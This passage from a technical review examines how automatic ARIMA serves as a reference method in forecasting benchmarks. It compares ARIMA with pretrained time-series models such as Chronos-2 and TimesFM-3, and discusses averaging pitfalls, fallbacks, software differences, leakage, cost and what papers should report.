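| Quarterly | 11.08 | 10.31 | 10.29 | 10.52 | 10.84 |
| Monthly | 14.38 | 13.01 | 13.53 | 13.08 | 13.74 |
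| Weekly | 9.01 | 7.83 | – | – | 7.43 |
| Daily | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Hourly | 42.95 | 42.98 | – | – | 11.68 |

ARIMA comes fourth of the five on yearly series, third on quarterly, second on monthly and first on daily, where the five scores are almost equal. The archive has no plain ARIMA scores for weekly and hourly series, probably because of the computing time. To calculate the likelihood, the software carries forward a set of numbers roughly as long as the model's longest lag. The work per observation grows at least with the square of that length. An ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1) model needs about 15 of these numbers for monthly data but 171 for hourly data with a weekly season, so each hourly observation takes at least 130 times as much work.

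### What a blank cell does to an average

Missing scores can distort a comparison without anyone noticing. *FFORMPP* (2019), a paper on predicting which method will suit a series, reports an overall MASE on M4 of 1.59 for auto.arima, 1.69 for Theta and 1.53 for the competition's winner. By these figures, auto.arima appears to be 6% better than Theta and only 4% worse than the winner.

But auto.arima's overall MASE of 1.59 covers only the yearly to weekly series. It has no score for daily or hourly series, and weighting its other scores by the number of series gives exactly 1.59. The overall figures for Theta and the winner include the daily series, on which almost every method has a high MASE. On the yearly to weekly series alone, the winner averages about 1.45 and Theta about 1.62. Auto.arima is therefore almost 10% worse than the winner, rather than 4%, and only 2% better than Theta.

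### Floor, competent default and best known method

Much of the disagreement about automatic ARIMA arises because people use it as a reference in three different ways. The first is as a floor, the accuracy anyone can get with no effort. The seasonal naive forecast provides this, and a method that can't beat it is not useful for forecasting. The second is as a competent default, the accuracy a sensible person would get from good free software without special effort. The third is as the best known method, which a new method has to beat before its inventors can call it the most accurate.

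Suppose a new method has a MASE of 1.20 on the M4 series, with errors averaged as Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos did. Naive 2 can serve as the minimum standard, and FFORMA can stand in for the best known method.

| Job | Reference | Its MASE | New method's error in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Naive 2 | 1.44 | 17% lower |
| Competent default | auto.arima | 1.24 | 3% lower |
| Best known method | FFORMA | 1.17 | 3% higher |

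All three comparisons are correct, but any one of them could mislead on its own. A paper that reports only the first can claim a 17% improvement, although a firm that already runs auto.arima would gain 3%. If the paper reports only the second and treats ARIMA as the best statistical method, readers will think the new method sets a record, although FFORMA did better in 2018. Averaging ETS and auto.arima, which gives a MASE of 1.22, would already have achieved half of the apparent gain.

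The opposite mistake is to require every method to beat the best one. A reviewer who followed that rule would reject auto.arima, and would also reject the new method for being 3% worse than FFORMA, even if it were a single model that ran in a hundredth of the time.

Automatic ARIMA also can't replace the naive forecast as the minimum standard, because on some data it is less accurate. On M4's daily series, the two versions that Ingel and colleagues ran had errors 3% to 4% larger than those of the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation. A new method with errors 3% smaller than the stepwise version's would still be about 1% worse than the naive forecast, but it would look like an improvement in a table with automatic ARIMA as the only reference.

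## Automatic ARIMA against neural and pretrained models

Automatic ARIMA is now far behind on the two benchmark collections that researchers commonly use to compare pretrained forecasting models. On GIFT-Eval in July 2026, its loss was 8.8% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, while the loss of Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, was 51.5% lower. But an October 2026 study of long monthly series found AutoARIMA about as accurate as Google's newest model, TimesFM-3. Both can be right, because the result depends on the kind of series and on how the researchers ran ARIMA.

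### The scores on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

*Zeus* (2026), a paper on another pretrained model, reports that GIFT-Eval has 23 datasets with 144,000 series. Combining each dataset with its frequencies and horizons gives 97 forecasting tasks, 55 of them with short horizons. The other collection, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, many of which also supply related series or extra variables.

The GIFT-Eval scores below date from 14 July 2026 and come from Chen and Wang (2026), *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*. The fev-bench scores come from Saha and Shmakov (2026), *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, which introduced Walmart's model iAmTime. A dash means the source gives no score.

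| Method | GIFT-Eval loss relative to seasonal naive | fev-bench skill score | fev-bench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.912 | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | – | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.516 | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.490 | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Toto-2 (largest version) | – | 49.2% | 74.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 51.5% | 73.8% |
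| iAmTime | – | 51.6% | 75.9% |

The five methods below the ensemble are pretrained models. Neural networks without pretraining scored much closer to AutoARIMA. Chen and Wang list three, DeepAR, DLinear and N-BEATS, with GIFT-Eval scores between 0.816 and 0.853.

Newer models have since lowered the best score. In September, the model t0-beta reached 0.474 and ranked third among the pretrained models compared in *$t_0$* (2026), behind TimesFM-3 and Granite-PatchTST-FM. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) classifies the benchmark series by eight structural features, and TimesFM-3 came first on at least five of these in every group of tasks.

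### How the benchmarks combine their scores

Both collections use the quantile loss to score forecasts of the whole range of possible outcomes. Suppose a method forecasts a 90% chance that sales will be below 150 units. If actual sales are 160, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they are 130, it is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The average over several quantiles depends on the prediction intervals as well as the central forecast, so intervals that are too narrow also worsen ARIMA's score.

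GIFT-Eval divides a method's loss on each of 97 tasks by the seasonal naive loss on the same task, then takes the geometric mean of the ratios. If a method halves the seasonal naive loss on one task and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, the same as seasonal naive's score, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 1.25. The geometric mean also lets the reader compare two methods directly by dividing their scores. Chronos-2 scored 0.485 and AutoARIMA scored 0.912, a ratio of 0.53, so Chronos-2's loss was on average 47% lower than AutoARIMA's.

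As in the BigQuery tests, every task has the same weight, so M4's 48,000 monthly series count as a single task.

On fev-bench, the skill score is a method's average percentage improvement over seasonal naive, and the win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons with other methods that it wins. AutoARIMA has a higher skill score than the statistical ensemble but a lower win rate, so it improves more on seasonal naive when it does well.

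Some papers report average ranks instead. *TW3Cast* (2026) ranks 129 methods on each task and averages the ranks, including every method that had complete GIFT-Eval results on 14 September 2026. If a laboratory submitted ten variants of one good model, AutoARIMA could drop ten places without any change in its forecasts. Ranks therefore can't show how much accuracy a forecaster would gain by switching methods.

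Saha and Shmakov also split fev-bench by the information each task supplies, and report the statistical ensemble, not AutoARIMA alone, for this split. Their skill scores imply that Chronos-2's loss was about 24% lower than the ensemble's on the 32 tasks with one series and no extra variables, 33% lower on the 42 tasks with extra variables, and 44% lower on the 26 tasks with several related series. Part of the overall lead therefore probably comes from information that an ordinary ARIMA model can't use. For someone who has only the series, the 24% figure is the better guide.

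### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

The October study is the simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues, which also measured selection error using the same nine known processes and four series lengths. It mainly compared the classical methods with TimesFM-3, a network with 330 million parameters that Google released on 31 August 2026. The network rescales a series, cuts it into blocks of 32 consecutive values and passes them through 20 layers, in which each block can use information from earlier ones. It then produces nine quantiles for every future period in one pass, without anyone estimating coefficients or choosing an order for the new series.

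Unlike AutoARIMA, TimesFM-3 received no seasonal period, only the raw numbers. Over the 12-period horizon, the results were:

| Simulated process | Result |
|---|---|
| One-term autoregression | TimesFM-3 at least as accurate at every length |
| ARIMA(1,0,1) | TimesFM-3 at least as accurate up to 96 observations, AutoARIMA ahead at 200 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | small differences |
| Seasonal ARIMA | TimesFM-3 far ahead at 24 observations, AutoARIMA 21% to 24% better from 48 |
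| Seasonal exponential smoothing | AutoARIMA 4% to 12% better from 48 observations |
| Wandering level with one large jump | TimesFM-3 slightly ahead, with much narrower intervals |
| Growth that levels off | varies with length, TimesFM-3 ahead of AutoARIMA at 96 |
| Demand with many zeros | TimesFM-3 ahead on MASE, AutoARIMA ahead on squared error |
| Autoregression with volatile spells | point forecasts level, AutoARIMA's intervals too narrow |

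In 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than AutoARIMA in 11 and significantly less accurate in 9. The difference was not significant in the other 16. TimesFM-3 beat all the other classical methods much more clearly.

The result for demand with many zeros shows how much the error measure can matter. About 70% of the values are zero, so a forecast at or near zero has the lowest expected absolute error. Always forecasting zero gave a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length, but a firm that followed this forecast would hold no stock.

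AutoARIMA's advantage on seasonal data depends on having enough of it. These are the MASE scores for the seasonal ARIMA process:

| Observations | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.284 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 1.014 | 1.297 |
| 96 | 0.887 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 0.886 | 1.161 |

The seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 at every series length, scoring between 1.005 and 1.053. AutoARIMA, which fits no seasonal terms at 24 observations, scored about the same as seasonal naive at 48 and was clearly better only on longer series.

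This process favours AutoARIMA, whose candidates include the exact form that generated the data. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random coefficients, and the advantage remained. When they added outliers to the history, AutoARIMA was ahead at only two of the three longer lengths, by 15% and 5%. They also gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as two extra variables. Its error rose in seven of eight cases, so the lack of information about the period doesn't seem to explain its weakness on this process.

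TimesFM-3's main strength is that it rarely does very badly. Its MASE was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and length. AutoARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, or 1.62 without the two seasonal cases with only 24 observations. In the median case, TimesFM-3's MASE was 0.8% higher than the best method's, and AutoARIMA's was 3.2% higher. For a firm with thousands of dissimilar series and nobody to check them, the smaller worst-case error may matter more than the small difference in the median.

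This protection did not hold at long horizons. In a separate test of forecasts 48 periods ahead, excluding the process whose growth levels off, AutoARIMA had the smaller worst ratio over the last 24 periods, at 1.41 against 1.80. On the excluded process, the series stayed near 200 while TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128. With 200 observations, TimesFM-3's MASE on that process was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline.

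### Real monthly data

Ebrahim and colleagues also ran TimesFM-3 on the 1,000 monthly M4 series they used to test the combination, and on 101 series from FRED-MD, a database of US economic indicators. The FRED-MD test covers January 2025 to June 2026.

| Data and history | AutoARIMA MASE | TimesFM-3 MASE | TimesFM-3 compared with AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, last 24 months | 1.175 | 1.046 | 11% lower |
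| M4, last 48 months | 1.019 | 0.961 | 6% lower |
| M4, last 96 months | 0.979 | 0.942 | 4% lower |
| M4, full history | 0.939 | 0.929 | 1% lower |
| FRED-MD, last 240 months | 0.540 | 0.607 | 12% higher |

On M4 the pretrained model helps most when the history is short, as in the simulation. With 48 months or more, the plain average of AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta was within about 1% of TimesFM-3. FFORMA, from the 2018 competition, was more accurate than TimesFM-3 on these series, with an OWA of 0.831 against 0.862. AutoARIMA's OWA was 0.891.

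AutoARIMA had the lowest average error of all the methods on FRED-MD, but the test is small and the differences among the leading methods were not statistically significant. Much of TimesFM-3's higher average error came from a few series. In one group, it extrapolated the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. The median scores were close, at 0.411 for AutoARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3.

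M4 Monthly is one of GIFT-Eval's test datasets, but on this sample of it, TimesFM-3's quantile loss was only about 3% lower than AutoARIMA's in a test with several forecast dates per series. The lead of almost half on GIFT-Eval must therefore come mainly from other tasks. Hourly and more frequent data are a likely source, because they often have several seasonal patterns and AutoARIMA handles only one.

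### Five lags against 512

ARIMA's default limits also restrict it most on high-frequency data. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, pointed out that most automatic ARIMA packages use about five past values by default, while the networks they compete with use hundreds. On hourly data without a seasonal period, five lags cover only five hours. With a period of 24, auto.arima can use values up to 53 hours old, which is still less than a week.

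Their alternative, Auto-AR, drops the moving average terms, which makes each fit much simpler:

1. A KPSS test decides whether to take a first difference.
2. BIC chooses the number of past values, usually from a range of up to 512.
3. The software estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood on a graphics card, using all the series in the dataset together.

With 512 hourly values, the model can use what happened at the same hour yesterday and in each of the last three weeks. Xu and colleagues compared it with pretrained models on seven datasets with four horizons each, a standard test of long-horizon forecasting. Lower root mean squared error (RMSE) is better:

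| Method | Average RMSE | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.896 | about 10 |
| TimesFM, first version, without further training | 0.574 | 200 million |
| DLinear, a linear neural network | 0.567 | 700,000 |
| Autoregression with long lags, untuned | 0.556 | 513 |
| Auto-AR | 0.551 | up to 513 |
| MOMENT, a pretrained model | 0.550 | 385 million |
| TTM, a pretrained model | 0.538 | 5 million |

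TTM's RMSE is 40% lower than AutoARIMA's but only 2.4% lower than that of Auto-AR, a linear regression on long lags. If AutoARIMA were the only classical method in the comparison, pretraining would appear to produce a gain that Auto-AR almost matches.

Long lags may not explain all of Auto-AR's advantage, since it also pools the series in a dataset, while AutoARIMA fits each one alone. The study also predates Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, so it doesn't measure how much of their lead a long autoregression would remove. Its results are still a strong reason to include a long autoregression as a second reference method on hourly data.

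### Time limits and fallbacks

Long seasonal periods make ARIMA slow, so researchers often set a time limit. *TACTiS* switched to an ARIMA(1,0,1) with no seasonal terms after 30 minutes. It also treated a fit as failed if the fitted values were not finite, or if fewer than a fifth of the simulated future paths were finite and within a factor of 1,000 of the data. It capped the search tightly, at 3 for p and q and 2 for P and Q.

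The experiments used a score for the total of all series in a dataset, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Frequency | auto.arima | TACTiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic indicators | monthly | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| Electricity | hourly | 0.077 | 0.021 |
| Road traffic | hourly | 0.222 | 0.071 |
| KDD Cup | hourly | 0.625 | 0.237 |
| Solar power | 10 minutes | 0.994 | 0.311 |

The methods score about the same on the monthly data, but auto.arima's score is 2.6 to 3.7 times as high on the other datasets. Some of that gap comes from the advantage of a network that models all the series jointly, but fits are also most likely to hit the limit on the high-frequency datasets. For 10-minute data with a daily pattern, the seasonal period is 144, so an ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1) carries forward about 147 numbers, almost ten times as many as for monthly data.

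The fallback works badly for solar power. Suppose the forecast starts at midnight and the ARIMA(1,0,1) has $\phi_1$ = 0.95. After 36 steps, or six hours, 16% of the distance from the long-run mean remains. The forecast rises towards the average output while it is still dark, then stays near that level as the sun climbs. The seasonal naive forecast would at least repeat yesterday's curve. To judge how much of the gap is due to ARIMA itself, a reader needs to know how many series used the fallback.

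GIFT-Eval's rule for slow runs is more lenient towards ARIMA. According to Chen and Wang's appendix, a run that exceeds the time limit is given the seasonal naive result, which has a ratio of 1, and this pulls AutoARIMA's average towards 1. If 20 of the 97 tasks had used this fallback, the average ratio on the other 77 would be 0.89 instead of 0.912. If half had used it, the ratio on the rest would be about 0.83. Chronos-2, at 0.485, would still be far ahead, so the fallback can't account for most of the gap.

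### Fixed orders and missing seasons

In some papers, "ARIMA" means a model whose order was not selected automatically for each series. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, compared six pretrained models with a fixed-order ARIMA, a running average and a random walk with drift. They describe the ARIMA as modelling local autocorrelation and non-stationarity, and mention no seasonal terms.

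One of their three datasets is hourly electricity demand on Poland's national grid, which has strong daily and weekly patterns. At a horizon of 12 hours, the best pretrained models had an sMAPE of about 3.9%, compared with 14% for the ARIMA and 13% for the running average. Readers can learn little about how good the pretrained models are from a comparison with a reference that does slightly worse than a constant forecast. An automatic seasonal ARIMA with a period of 24, or the seasonal naive forecast, would have been a much harder test, though the pretrained models might well have passed it.

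On daily closing prices of a US share index fund, which have little seasonality, the methods had nearly equal errors at a one-day horizon. The error was 0.79% for the random walk with drift and 0.82% for Chronos-2. At a horizon of 252 trading days, it was 8.64% for Chronos-2 and 9.68% for the fixed-order ARIMA.

Even an automatic procedure needs the right seasonal period. Ebrahim and colleagues showed this by rerunning the classical methods with a statistical test for seasonality instead of the known period. The test needs at least three cycles, so it classified every series with 24 observations as non-seasonal. On the seasonal ARIMA process, the seasonal naive forecast's MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26, because with a period of 1 the forecast repeats the last value. AutoARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30 because it had no seasonal terms at that length either way.

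Omitting the period also made TimesFM-3 the best method. Its MASE of 1.45 was much worse than that of seasonal naive when the period was known. In business, the analyst usually knows that the data are monthly, so supplying the period is the fairer default.

### Differences between R, StatsForecast and pmdarima

Two programs described as running the Hyndman-Khandakar algorithm can search different models. On monthly data, a cap on the sum of the orders limits StatsForecast's stepwise search to 96 combinations, compared with 324 in R. By default, the Python library pmdarima still compares models by plain AIC and chooses the seasonal difference with the OCSB test, whereas R now uses AICc and seasonal strength.

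Ebrahim and colleagues checked their results from StatsForecast 2.1.1 against R's forecast package 9.0.2. The scores were usually close when both programs chose seasonal models, but the two programs' ARIMA scores differed by 25% on seasonal series of 24 observations.

The largest disagreement between StatsForecast and R involved exponential smoothing, the usual companion to ARIMA in these comparisons. On the seasonal ARIMA process with 96 observations, StatsForecast's AutoETS had a MASE of 2.41 and R's had 1.04. StatsForecast's estimate of the seasonal smoothing parameter was near zero, which keeps the seasonal pattern almost fixed, while R's estimate was high. The first score alone would wrongly suggest that exponential smoothing can't handle drifting seasons. Refitting a sample of series in a second program is an easy way to catch such errors.

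### Test series that a model may have seen

A pretrained model may have learned from the test data, because most public datasets are widely used. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit by Meyer and others, which examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. The audit found that an overlap of 0.1% could change the percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

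According to Chen and Wang, leakage occurs when a model has trained on the outcomes it must forecast. Training on the earlier history of a test series is not leakage in itself, since ARIMA uses that history too. The first Chronos models, for example, trained on M4's monthly series without the final 18 months, which form the test period.

The benchmarks rely heavily on developers to declare whether their training data overlap the test sets. GIFT-Eval entries include this declaration in their descriptions, and Chen and Wang caution that these declarations are not an independent audit. The fev-bench table marks 28% of tasks as affected by overlap for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 8% for Toto 1.0, and fills in those scores by a set rule. It marks none for Chronos-2 or iAmTime, which have the highest skill scores.

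Data recorded after training ended offer a cleaner test. FRED-MD's 2025–2026 values postdate the documented training data of TimesFM-3, and AutoARIMA had the lowest average error on them. Over the last eight months of that period, AutoARIMA's MASE was 0.722 and TimesFM-3's was 0.857. The Polish electricity data, from 2024 and 2025, also lie outside the known training collections, but the pretrained models still had a very large lead over a weak ARIMA. That result and the simulation, where actual values cannot leak, suggest that pretrained models have real skill on new series. It remains uncertain how much of their lead on public benchmarks depends on leakage.

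### Counting the cost

ARIMA has to be fitted to each series, while most of a pretrained model's computation is done in advance. On fev-bench, the median time per task was 198.7 seconds for AutoARIMA and 2.7 seconds for Chronos-2. But TabPFN-TS-3, a pretrained model that ranks between TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 by win rate, took 1,796 seconds.

Such figures usually compare different hardware. Ebrahim and colleagues timed both methods on the same 200 seasonal series of 96 values:

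| Method and hardware | Milliseconds per series |
|---|---|
| AutoARIMA, one processor core | 2,370 |
| TimesFM-3, 12 processor threads | 47 |
| TimesFM-3, one consumer graphics card | 25 |

In elapsed time, the graphics card is 95 times faster than AutoARIMA on one core. But ARIMA fits are independent of each other, so a firm can run them in parallel on all its cores. TimesFM-3 uses about 565 milliseconds of processor time per series across the 12 threads, and AutoARIMA uses roughly four times as much. In the study's main run, four classical methods took 7.3 minutes on 22 cores, and TimesFM-3 took 3.2 minutes.

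At these speeds, 100,000 series would take about 66 core-hours with AutoARIMA and 16 thread-hours with TimesFM-3. At the $0.05 per core-hour used earlier for the order caps, and counting a thread as a core, AutoARIMA would cost $3.29 and TimesFM-3 would cost $0.78. Both amounts are trivial for a firm with that many products.

With a limited search, ARIMA can take less processor time than TimesFM-3. The exhaustive search over small monthly models with a cap of 2 took 0.144 seconds per series on one core, about a quarter of TimesFM-3's processor time. This ratio is only approximate because the two timings come from different computers and series. For a single series, the network saves no time, because loading it takes 2 to 4 seconds, about as long as AutoARIMA needs for the whole job.

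A pretrained model's licence can also add to its cost. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's weights, so a company that wants to use them needs a separate agreement. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 have open licences that permit commercial use.

### What a paper should report

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, propose a minimum set of disclosures for pretrained models, including the source of their training data, the information available at prediction time and the computing budget. Automatic ARIMA needs a similar list, which fits in a short appendix:

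- **Software version:** the package, its version and the function, such as auto.arima in forecast 9.0.2.
- **Seasonal period:** the value for each dataset, and whether the researcher set it or a test chose it.
- **Order caps:** the limits on p, q, P and Q, and on their sum if the search applies one.
- **Model limit:** the largest number of models the stepwise search could fit, and how many searches reached it.
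- **Approximation:** whether the search ranked models by approximate scores, and which information criterion it used.
- **History length:** how many observations ARIMA received, and whether the competing models received the same ones.
- **Failures and fallbacks:** the time limit, the definition of a failed fit, the replacement forecast, and the number of series in each dataset that received it.
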